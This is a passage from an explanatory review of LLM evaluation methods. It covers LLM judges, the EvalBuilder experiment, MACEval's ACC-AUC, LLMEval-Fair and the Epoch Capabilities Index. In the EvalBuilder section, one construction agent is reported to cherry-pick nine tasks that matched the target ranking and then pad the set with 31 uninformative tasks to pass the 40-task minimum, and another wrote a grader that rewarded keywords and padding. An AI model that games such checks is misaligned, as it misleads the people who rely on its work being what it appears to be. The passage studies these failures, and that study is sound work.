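The best methods combine the two sources. People label a random sample of answers, the judge grades these and many more, and the sample shows by how much the judge's average is off. Unlike the formula of Lee and colleagues, this also uses the human labels as direct evidence of the model's score, but it requires the sample to represent the whole test. Let r be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with an unlimited number of verdicts from the judge, each human label is then worth at most

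1 / (1 − r²)

labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues show that r² cannot exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model, so the factor cannot exceed two.

Often it is lower. Suppose that a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are also correct 80% of the time. The correlation is highest if the judge fails all the wrong answers and makes its mistakes only by rejecting right ones. In this best case r² is 0.375, so 1,000 human labels are worth 1,600. For judges A and B, the formula gives these values:

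| | Model with a true rate of 50% | Model with a true rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 labels with judge A are worth at most | 1,980 | 1,750 |
| 1,000 labels with judge B are worth at most | 5,260 | 3,730 |

Judge A's verdicts on the 80% model are correct 88% of the time, so the judge is more accurate than the model and the theorem's limit does not apply. The saving is still less than half. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw a saving of more than half, and only when one of the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. With a new model the situation is usually the opposite, because the model may well be better than any available judge.

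The condition concerns how accurately the judge grades, and a judge can be better at grading a task than at solving it. With a reliable reference answer, a judge may be able to grade a model stronger than itself, and a program that checks the result can be more accurate still. For open-ended work with neither, such as the conversations in Bloom, there is no comparable way to make the judge more accurate than the model.

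The theorem is about precise scores for single models. A judge can still find the most worrying transcripts among thousands or show that one model is much worse than another, because neither task needs an exact rate. But to show that a new model is two points better than the last one, someone has to label at least half as many answers as they would without a judge, unless the judge grades more accurately than the model answers.

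## EvalBuilder: whether agents can build a benchmark that ranks models correctly

In a benchmark, the judge's errors add to those of the tasks it grades. *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tests tasks and judge together against an outside standard. The experiment gave agents the scores of several models on an expensive benchmark and asked them to build a cheap one that ranks models in the same order.

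Agent benchmarks are expensive to run because they let a model work on each task for dozens of steps, so a cheaper substitute would be useful. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one run of SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and one run of SWE-bench Multimodal, which has longer tasks, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Developers repeat such runs whenever they change the model, the prompt or the software around it.

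### What the agent has to build

The experiment uses two reference benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified with 500 software repair tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 89 command-line tasks. Ten target models have scores on both. The construction agent sees the scores and work logs of seven: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The other three, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, are held out, so the agent sees neither their scores nor their logs.

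The agent has 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a program that grades the answers from 0 to 1. The program may run code, look for keywords, call a judge model or combine several methods. A model's score is its average over all tasks. Each new task asks for a single short written answer, but the scores are meant to predict how models perform on the reference benchmarks, which involve longer practical work in a code repository or at a command line.

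The agent starts by studying the logs and writing a first set of tasks. It collects answers from the seven visible models, grades them and runs a fixed script that compares the new scores with the reference. It then looks for a specific fault, such as two models in the wrong order or a task that every model solves. It makes a change and tries again. The system saves the tasks and the grading program after each round, so the agent can return to an earlier version. At the end, the agent submits one saved version or combines tasks from several. Nine of the ten runs ended before the 16-hour limit.

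An agent could cheat by inventing answers that produce the right ranking, or it could tune its tasks to the seven models it knows. To guard against both, the system blocks queries to any other model during construction. After submission, the system discards the agent's collected answers, sends the final tasks to all ten models and grades their new answers with the submitted program.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these safeguards do not cover the grading program. The automatic check before submission requires at least 40 tasks, with answers from every visible model for 80% of them, but does not test whether each task has a sensible grading rule. In one of GPT-5.4's tasks, the target model has to write a function that merges overlapping intervals. The task has a reasonable reference answer, but the grading program never uses it and gives every non-empty answer a score of 0.1.

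### Pairwise accuracy, bias and spread

Pairwise accuracy is the share of model pairs that the new benchmark puts in the same order as the reference:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in the same order on both) / (pairs with different reference scores)

Ties on the reference drop out, while ties on the new benchmark count as errors. A random order without ties gets 0.5 on average. Two further measures compare the scores themselves:

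bias = average of (new score − reference score)

spread = (standard deviation of new scores) / (standard deviation of reference scores)

Suppose three models have these scores:

| | Reference | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 82% |
| Model B | 70% | 80% |
| Model C | 60% | 78% |

All three pairs are in the right order, so pairwise accuracy is 1. The bias is (2 + 10 + 18) / 3, or +10 points. The gaps between models have shrunk to a fifth, so the spread is 0.2. On a test of 50 pass-or-fail tasks, A's two-point lead over B is a single task, so one unlucky answer could turn it into a tie.

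An agent can correct the bias and the spread by rescaling the scores. Here, subtracting 80 from each new score, multiplying by five and adding 70 restores the reference scores exactly. But this also multiplies the effect of an unlucky answer by five, so a spread near 1 does not show that a benchmark can tell similar models apart.

### Results close to random ordering

Five models acted as construction agents, once for each reference. The table shows their results with fresh answers:

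| Construction agent | Reference | All pairs | Visible models only | Pairs with a held-out model | Bias (points) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench | 0.489 | 0.381 | 0.583 | +27.7 | 0.263 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Terminal-Bench | 0.622 | 0.667 | 0.583 | +13.4 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench | 0.444 | 0.571 | 0.333 | +33.6 | 0.121 |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.417 | +15.8 | 0.057 |
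| Claude Opus 4.7 | Terminal-Bench | 0.689 | 0.619 | 0.750 | −20.7 | 0.641 |
| GLM-5.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 0.571 | 0.550 | 0.591 | −6.0 | 0.985 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 0.405 | 0.700 | 0.136 | −17.3 | 3.906 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 0.429 | 0.550 | 0.318 | +1.8 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Verified | 0.619 | 0.550 | 0.682 | +7.9 | 0.202 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | SWE-bench Verified | 0.595 | 0.500 | 0.682 | +22.2 | 0.265 |

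Overall pairwise accuracy averaged 0.53, barely better than random ordering. The best benchmark, which Opus 4.7 built for Terminal-Bench, ordered 31 of 45 model pairs correctly. Six of the ten benchmarks shrank the differences between models by more than half.

Accurate scores did not guarantee a good ranking. The benchmark DeepSeek-V4-Flash built for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest average error, three points per model, but ordered only 43% of pairs of models correctly. The one DeepSeek-V4-Pro built for the same reference made the differences between models almost four times too large and mostly got the order wrong.

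Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agents show promise but that their benchmarks cannot yet replace the expensive ones. They also suggest that agents that are better at coding and research build better benchmarks. The evidence for this is thin, because although Opus 4.7 has the best average, GPT-5.4 came first on SWE-bench Verified and did worse than random on Terminal-Bench.

### Fitting the benchmark to the models at hand

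Several agents believed that they had done much better, because they measured success on the answers they had collected from the seven visible models. This is overfitting: the benchmark reproduces the accidents of the examples used to build it, and the agreement disappears with new examples. For five runs, the paper gives the pairwise accuracy on visible models both during construction and with fresh answers:

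| Construction agent and reference | During construction | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench Verified | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| GLM-5.2, SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench | 0.29 | 0.57 |

In the first run, the clearest case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found that most of its programming tasks were so easy that they didn't separate the models. It wrote more tasks and selected nine on which the models' scores happened to match the reference ranking. The system rejected this version because it had fewer than the required 40 tasks, so the agent added 31 on which all seven models scored the same. The new version met the minimum, but its ranking still depended only on the same nine tasks.

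Overfitting can also happen without anyone choosing tasks so deliberately. Seven models form only 21 pairs, so the pairwise accuracy of a random ranking has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The best of ten random rankings would have an accuracy of about 0.74 on average. GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting test results, a judge's verdicts and structural checks, and its best mixture scored 0.75.

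The last row suggests that overfitting doesn't explain every change. DeepSeek-V4-Flash spent almost seven more hours on its Terminal-Bench tasks without saving any change to them or to the grading program, yet its accuracy doubled when the system collected fresh answers. Some of the declines in the other runs may be the same kind of noise.

For SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 wrote a grading program that rewarded keywords, signs of code and tests, and answers of a certain length. It gave high scores to non-solutions that Zhu and colleagues made from the keywords, an empty function and some padding. In this run, Kimi K2.6 had also been answering under the name of Kimi K2.5, so one of the three held-out models was not really new.

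Opus 4.7's program for the same reference stored a judge's verdicts by task and model name, so it could apply the verdict on a visible model's old answer to a new one. Held-out models had no stored verdicts, so they received none of the penalties that the judge had imposed on some answers. If the held-out models are stronger than most of the others, this mistake would have helped to rank them correctly. They did better against the visible models (15 of 19 pairs) than among themselves, where all three tied.

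DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the largest gap between known and new models. On SWE-bench Verified, it got 14 of 20 visible pairs right but only three of the 22 that involved a held-out model. Earlier work gives reason to expect trouble with new models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested methods that estimate a model's full score from 50 items, using other models' complete results. When the new models resembled the old ones, one simple method had 37% less error than averaging 50 random items. Developers mostly want to evaluate models that are better than all earlier ones, and for those, most methods lost their advantage over the plain average.

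### How much ten models can show

The 45 pairs in the Terminal-Bench results are not 45 independent tests, because each model appears in nine of them. If a benchmark wrongly puts the best model last, all nine of that model's pairs are wrong. A random ranking of the ten models has about an 8% chance of getting 31 or more pairs right, compared with less than 1% if the pairs were independent. If ten benchmarks each produced a random ranking, the best of them would get 31 or more pairs right more than half the time.

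The same applies to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result on held-out models. If the three held-out models are the best of the ten, a benchmark that ranks all ten at random has about a 6% chance of ordering at most three of the 21 pairs between held-out and visible models correctly. That chance would be below 0.1% if the pairs were independent. One such result in ten runs could be bad luck, so it is consistent with overfitting but does not prove it.

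Each agent also had only one run per reference, so its usual performance is unknown. An average of ten independent random rankings would have a standard error of about four percentage points, so 0.53 is compatible with either no skill or a modest amount. The experiment is well designed but has too little data to rank the agents. The five construction agents are also older than the strongest models of December 2026, which might do better.

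### A reference that has lost its standing

A low score in EvalBuilder can also mean that the reference is wrong. SWE-bench Verified was once a strong choice of reference, and 93 software developers helped check it, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10% of its tasks contained errors, and now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, eight months before EvalBuilder. Its audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter the task description did not mention. The model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes, and it correctly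 worked out which parameter to add.

Contamination matters for EvalBuilder because its agents must write new tasks. If a model's reference score is high partly because it remembers the old problems, a sound new benchmark should rank it lower, but pairwise accuracy would count that as an error. Agents that reproduced the reference ranking perfectly would also reproduce the effect of contamination. The SWE-bench Verified results are therefore weaker evidence of the new benchmarks' quality than the Terminal-Bench results.

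The order of the models is uncertain even on a sound reference benchmark. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that close ranks on public agent leaderboards often do not show that one model is better than the other. On Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, two models that each solve 60% of such tasks on average will differ by more than seven points about a third of the time if they get one attempt per task. EvalBuilder excludes exact ties but counts a lead of a fraction of a point as much as a lead of 30 points.

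### Why other automatic benchmarks report correlations above 0.9

MACEval's average correlation with established rankings was 0.95, and papers on other automatic benchmarks report similar figures. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote a benchmark on which 12 models' scores correlated at 0.967 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. *YourBench* (2025) describes a system that turns documents into test questions. The system used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to make new versions of seven parts of the older test MMLU, and the new versions ranked eight models in the original order.

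These systems had an easier assignment, since they copied tests of short questions with other short questions. As with MACEval, a wide range of ability among the models can also raise the correlation, and pairwise accuracy depends on that range too. Let σ be the standard deviation of the models' true scores and ε the random error in each measured score. If both follow a normal distribution, one can expect roughly

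correlation with true scores = σ / √(σ² + ε²)

pairwise accuracy = ½ + arctan(σ/ε) / π

with the angle in radians. A test of 50 pass-or-fail tasks has a random error of about six points. The same test then gives very different results in different pools of models:

| Standard deviation of true scores | Expected correlation | Expected pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.96 | 91% |
| 10 points | 0.86 | 83% |
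| 4 points | 0.55 | 69% |
| 2 points | 0.32 | 60% |

A correlation of 0.96 and a pairwise accuracy of 69% can therefore describe one and the same test.

Real data show the same effect. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured the smallest gap between two models' scores that a reduced test can detect, that is, order correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten questions chosen by the same method, the smallest detectable gap was six points for both BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and GPQA. Yet the rank correlation with the full test was 0.73 for BIG-Bench Hard, where the models' scores ranged from 25 to 75%, and only 0.43 for GPQA, where they ranged from 21 to 45%.

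In a comparison of 32 models of the same size, a 25-question version of MMLU-Pro could not reliably order models less than five points apart, and 51% of the pairs were that close. Separating models of similar strength often took 250 questions, and at that size, choosing questions at random worked about as well as the more elaborate methods.

The ten models in EvalBuilder seem to have similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, because the benchmark DeepSeek-V4-Flash built came within three points of those scores on average but still got most of the order wrong. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of four points, even 50 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified itself would order only about 69% of pairs correctly. So 69% is a fairer target than 100%, and the best agent on this reference reached 62%.

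Zhu and colleagues do not report how such a random sample would have done, so it is unclear whether writing new tasks has any advantage over reusing old ones. There are also better ways to choose old tasks than at random. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents had solved. Across eight benchmarks, this removed 44 to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking, but predicted the scores themselves less reliably. This method saves less money than a 50-question exam and keeps any contamination in the old tasks, but it needs no new grading program.

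## ACC-AUC, LLMEval-Fair and the Epoch Capabilities Index: scores meant to stay comparable over time

When a test gets new items in every round, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that models have improved. If a model scores 60% in January and its successor scores 70% in July on new items, the successor may be better, or the July items may be easier. EvoProbe could compare its two rounds because the same eight models took both, but a test that runs for years can't rely on having the same models in every round.

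MACEval tries to keep difficulty constant by rule, so that level 3 of a task is equally hard in every interview. LLMEval-Fair draws random questions from one large private bank, so every draw should be about equally hard. The Epoch Capabilities Index lets difficulty vary between tests and estimates it from the scores of models that have taken several of them.

### ACC-AUC: adding up accuracy until the model fails

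ACC-AUC, named after the area under a curve, is the sum of a model's accuracies in a MACEval interview. A model with accuracies of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 at levels 1 to 5 has an ACC-AUC of 2.5, and the highest level it reaches is 4.

Chen and colleagues define the area as an integral from the first level to the first level failed. An integral needs a continuous curve, but an interview produces only separate points. Joining the points with straight lines would give an area of 2.0 in this example. The published scores must be plain sums, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.9 in multiplication without getting past level 1, and straight lines would have given it at most 0.5.

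ACC-AUC is appealing because new results can be interpreted without rerunning old models. In an additional experiment, the target model solved systems of equations, and the level was the number of unknowns. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.1/3 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.8/1. If a model years from now scored 6.4/8, it would clearly have reached a higher level, since each level would still mean the same number of unknowns.

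This works only if the items match their levels. The tree question printed in MACEval doesn't match any level, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's highest level in debugging depended on the interviewer. Replacing the interviewer could therefore change the scale.

The score also depends on the distance between levels. If each level removed 5% more of a program instead of 10%, a model would pass through about twice as many levels and its area would roughly double. Debugging scores in MACEval go up to 17.9, while no model scored above 0.9 on the longer arithmetic expressions, so a simple total over all tasks would mostly reflect debugging.

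### Why the utility-capability ratio does not rank models

To combine tasks with such different scales, Chen and colleagues divide each area by a level and add up the results. They call this the utility-capability ratio. For the model with an area of 2.5, dividing by the highest level reached gives 2.5/4 = 0.625. The printed formula divides by the first level failed, which would give 2.5/5 = 0.5.

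The published totals follow from the highest level reached. The table shows the calculation for two models:

| Setting | Qwen2.5-7B | Ratio | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled text | 6.797/8 | 0.850 | 8.978/10 | 0.898 |
| Masked text | 3.003/4 | 0.751 | 6.062/7 | 0.866 |
| String parsing | 0.9/2 | 0.450 | 3.8/9 | 0.422 |
| Arithmetic, scale | 0.9/1 | 0.900 | 3.3/5 | 0.660 |
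| Arithmetic, operations | 0.5/1 | 0.500 | 0.9/3 | 0.300 |
| Tree traversal | 1.6/2 | 0.800 | 3.2/4 | 0.800 |
| Shortest path, nodes | 3.4/8 | 0.425 | 6.2/10 | 0.620 |
| Shortest path, edges | 2.6/4 | 0.650 | 4.9/8 | 0.613 |
| Code generation | 5.2/8 | 0.650 | 7.8/15 | 0.520 |
| Debugging | 9.8/13 | 0.754 | 17.8/22 | 0.809 |
| **Total, highest level reached** | | **6.729** | | **6.508** |
| Total, first level failed | | 5.065 | | 5.738 |

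The same calculation reproduces the published totals of all 15 language models. The choice of level affects the ranking, since the printed formula would put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of Qwen2.5-7B, while the formula actually used puts it behind.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the larger area in all ten settings, so it is the more capable of the two. Its total is lower because the ratio is the average accuracy over the levels a model reached, and a model that gets further adds levels where its accuracy is low. Even one extra right answer can lower the ratio. If the model with accuracies of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 also got one of ten questions right at level 5, its area would rise to 2.6 and its ratio would fall from 0.625 to 0.52.

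Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks 12th out of 15 on this measure. Chen and colleagues say the ratio measures how fully a model uses its capacity, and they observe that it has little to do with a model's performance rank. That reading is reasonable, but it means the ratio can't be used to track progress.

It also means that MACEval's correlation of 0.95 with established rankings probably does not come from the ratio. Chen and colleagues base that comparison on "normalized" results, in which they find that proprietary models dominate, but the best proprietary model by the ratio, GPT-4o, ranks only sixth. If the normalisation divides by the best score in the pool, every new record would lower all older models' results.

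### How luck decides where an interview stops

Bad luck can end an interview early. A model that can solve 10% of the items at some level will fail all ten questions with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The chance depends on the model's true accuracy and the number of questions:

| True accuracy at the level | All 10 wrong | All 20 wrong | All 50 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
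| 20% | 11% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Asking more questions therefore tends to raise the highest level. Suppose a model's accuracy has dropped to 10% and stays there however hard the items get. It will pass 1.9 further levels on average with ten questions per level, and 7.2 with 20. Its area will grow by about 0.3 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so ACC-AUC is comparable only between interviews with the same number of questions per level. Luck affects the highest level much more than it affects the area, and the ratio depends on both.

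Chen and colleagues found no such instability when they raised the number of questions from 10 to 50. Qwen2.5-72B's highest level stayed at 5 for masked text and 3 for trees. Its accuracy seems to fall steeply in both tasks. If it got all 50 questions wrong at level 4 of the tree task, its true accuracy there is probably below 6%, so luck is unlikely to change the result.

The stability tests support the tree and masked-text scores but not the whole table. They did not cover other tasks, in which a model goes through more levels with only a few right answers. In string parsing, Llama3.1-8B scored 0.7/4, which means seven right answers in 40. If its accuracy was the same at all four levels, there was a 47% chance that the interview would end before the model had passed the fourth. GPT-4.1 scored 3.6/10 on the same task, so even a strong model could spend several levels at low accuracy.

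### LLMEval-Fair: new questions from the same bank

*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difficulty steady without having to define it. Each model answers 1,000 questions chosen at random from a private bank of 220,000 graduate-level questions in 13 academic disciplines. The questions differ from run to run, but as long as the bank stays the same, no draw should be much harder than another.

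A bank of this size also limits the damage from leaked questions. Two runs share only four or five questions on average. If a company kept every question from ten runs, it would know about 4.5% of the bank. A new model that could answer 90% of the other questions would gain less than half a percentage point from memorising these.

A judge marks each answer from 0 to 3. LLMEval's *Leaderboard* names GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, as the judge. Zhang and colleagues compared the judge's marks with those of human experts and report 90% agreement.

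This figure is hard to interpret because most answers by the leading models are good. The top model on the leaderboard, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro, has an absolute score of 93.67 out of 100. That corresponds to an average mark of 2.81 out of 3, so at least 81% of its answers must have received full marks.

### What the relative score leaves out

LLMEval-Fair also reports a relative score, which is a model's absolute score as a percentage of the best model's:

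relative score = 100 × (absolute score) / (best model's absolute score)

DeepSeek-R1 has an absolute score of 91.23, so its relative score is 100 × 91.23 / 93.67 = 97.40. Dividing by the best score cancels out some changes in the test. If a stricter judge lowered every score by 10%, the relative scores would not change. But if it lowered every score by ten points, DeepSeek-R1's relative score would drop from 97.40 to 97.08, and a weaker model's would drop more.

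The relative score is the wrong one for tracking progress. If a new model scored 97, DeepSeek-R1's relative score would fall to 94.05 even though DeepSeek-R1 had not changed. If every model improved by the same proportion, no relative score would change. Only the absolute score can show improvement over the years, and this requires a judge that stays equally strict throughout.

Small differences in the absolute score are not reliable either. With 1,000 questions per model, the random draw of questions can produce a difference of up to about 2.3 points between two models near the top, if every answer is marked either right or wrong. Partial marks make this margin smaller. Doubao's 2.4-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 is just outside the 2.3-point margin, but the models in second to sixth place are less than one point apart.

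Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 60 models over 30 months. They report that rankings were stable, that the test revealed contamination which fixed benchmarks had missed, and that models reached a ceiling in memorised knowledge. Six models on the leaderboard score between 90 and 94 points, which fits the last finding. All the listed models are from 2025 or earlier, so the leaderboard doesn't show how newer models perform. The ceiling may also be partly due to the test, because even a perfect model would lose marks if the judge made mistakes or some questions were faulty.

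The main limitation of this method is that it depends on questions written by people. According to the project's website, LLMEval, they come from undergraduate homework, mid-term and final exams, and graduate entrance papers that were not public. Teachers had already written them, so a large bank took relatively little work to build, but the questions are only as hard as those set for students. MACEval can add another digit to a multiplication problem when models improve, but LLMEval-Fair has no comparable way to make its questions harder. Its researchers could add harder ones, but that would change the average difficulty, and new scores would not be comparable with old ones unless someone measured how much harder the new questions were.

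### Putting models and tests on one scale

Exam boards solve this problem with item response theory, a set of statistical methods that compare students who took different exams. Each student gets an ability and each question a difficulty, both on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to whole benchmarks. Their formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark is

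score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve is S-shaped, so scores flatten out near 0% and 100%.

This makes it possible to link two tests, which means placing their scores on one scale. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0, and a model scores 50% on it, so its ability is 0. The same model then scores 27% on a new test. If the slope is 1, the new test must have a difficulty of 1, because 1 / (1 + e¹) = 0.27. A newcomer scores 50% on the new test, so its ability is 1:

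| | Old test (difficulty 0) | New test (difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (ability 0) | 50% | 27% |
| Newcomer (ability 1) | 73% (predicted) | 50% |

Each model scored 50% on the only test that was current when it came out, but the newer model is clearly better. Finding this out did not require running it on the older test.

One shared model is enough only if the slope is known. Suppose a second shared model, with an ability of 2, scores 88% on the new test. With a slope of 1, it would have scored 73%. The curve that fits both shared models has a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.67, which puts the newcomer's ability at 0.67 rather than 1. Its lead over the old model shrinks by a third, although its score hasn't changed.

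Short tests also make the link imprecise. If the new test has 50 pass-or-fail items and only the first model links it to the old one, the newcomer's estimated ability of 1 has a margin of error of about 0.8, even if the slope is known. Four shared models with similar scores would reduce the margin to about 0.6. Most of the remaining error comes from the newcomer's own 50 answers.

Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, since these contribute little to the links. A program starts with the same values for every model and every benchmark, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

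The scores alone do not determine the zero point or the unit of the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, because only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This choice is arbitrary and does not affect any comparison between models.

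### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in. According to Epoch AI, a single benchmark tends to saturate within one to three years, so it can't show a longer trend. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some of its researchers co-wrote it, but the index belongs to Epoch AI alone.

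The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, keeps the logistic formula but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also estimates a range of plausible values for every other model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends of the curve provide little information about ability.

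The slope of a benchmark decides where it is useful. Two benchmarks in the index have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes:

| Expected score | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| At ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| At ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| At ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but it saturates sooner. WeirdML covers a wider range, but models must differ more in ability for it to separate them clearly.

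In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous best was GPT-6 Astra's 169. Six days later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record. For comparison, these are some of the earlier record holders in a table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of the trend:

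| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |

Neighbouring intervals overlap, so a lead of two or three points is uncertain, but the rise over the whole period is much larger than the intervals. Since September 2024, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress at that pace.

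### What a value of 174 means

A difference in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaning by itself, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing it with the gap between two familiar models. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, a bigger gap than GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But people's impressions of a model also depend on its speed and price, which the index doesn't measure.

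Epoch AI also converts index values back into expected scores on each benchmark. These scores show that older benchmarks now do little to distinguish frontier models. For models with index values of 169 and 174, the expected scores are 99.3% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, and 87% and 91% on WeirdML. Most of the evidence for a difference between the two models must come from harder benchmarks, which usually have results from fewer models.

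Ho and colleagues also tried to give the scale a meaning by comparing their estimates of models' abilities with METR's time horizons, which express what a model can do as the time a person would need for the same task. The ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that the common scale captures more than a typical benchmark does, though some single benchmarks explained more of the variation on fewer models.

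Such a scale is mainly useful for showing changes that no single test lasts long enough to record. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, 40%, in October 2024. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring because the method used to find such accelerations produces many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tested their version on artificial data without any acceleration, it still found one 38% of the time on average.

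Values can also change after publication. Every new result can alter the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and therefore the estimated ability of every model tested on it. Gemini 3 Pro has a value of 153.99 in the data for the article on the acceleration and 153.06 in the trend table. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page that compares this model with others, gives the best score in the index as 173, one point below the record announced in November. These shifts are small, but someone who compared one model's value from an old table with another's from a new one could mistake a shift for progress, so both values should come from the same fit.

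### Old models have to remain available

Researchers can link two benchmarks only if they have run some of the same models on both. Suppose they run new models only on new benchmarks and old models only on old ones. They could then add ten points to every new model's ability and every new benchmark's difficulty without changing any predicted score, so the data could not show how far the new models are ahead of the old ones.

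Anthropic's internal version of the index shows a milder form of this problem. It covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. According to *Epoch AI*, a web page of notes on the institute, few results connect the two groups, so Anthropic's values can't be compared directly with the public ones.

Old scores on a fixed benchmark remain usable after a company has retired the model, but a test with new items in every round requires running the old model again. Open-weight models are safer for this because anyone can download and keep them.

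The shared models must also be neither too weak nor too strong for the new test. Suppose a model with an ability of 0 takes a new test of 100 questions with a slope of 1. If it gets one right, the estimated difficulty is 4.6, and if it gets two right, 3.9, so a single lucky answer moves the estimate by 0.7. Between 50 and 51 right answers, the estimate moves by only 0.04. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because hardly any model did well on them.

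Old models therefore become less useful for linking rounds, even if they stay available. Evaluators have to replace them with newer ones every few rounds, and each replacement adds some error. If four models link each round to the next with 50 items each, and all score about 27%, one link has a standard error of about 0.16. After four independent links, the standard error doubles to 0.32, so scores can drift considerably over a long chain of short tests.

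### The judge and the test conditions have to stay the same

The formula attributes every change in a score to ability or difficulty, so a change of judge can look like a change in the model's ability. In the earlier example, switching from judge A to judge B lowered one model's score from 55% to 50%. On a test with a slope of 1, that drop lowers the model's estimated ability by 0.2. On a benchmark like WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, the same drop would equal 2.5 ECI points, or about two months of progress at the recent pace. The index itself would change less because it combines many benchmarks.

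If the new judge also grades the shared models' old answers and is equally strict with every model, only the test's estimated difficulty changes.

The same condition applies to the prompts, the tools and how much computing power a model may use. Some of Ho and colleagues' data came from other organisations, which did not always test models under the same conditions. If a company tests its new model with better tools than the old ones had, the new model will look more capable. Epoch AI calls the project an early attempt and says that the comparability of test conditions, among other things, still needs work.

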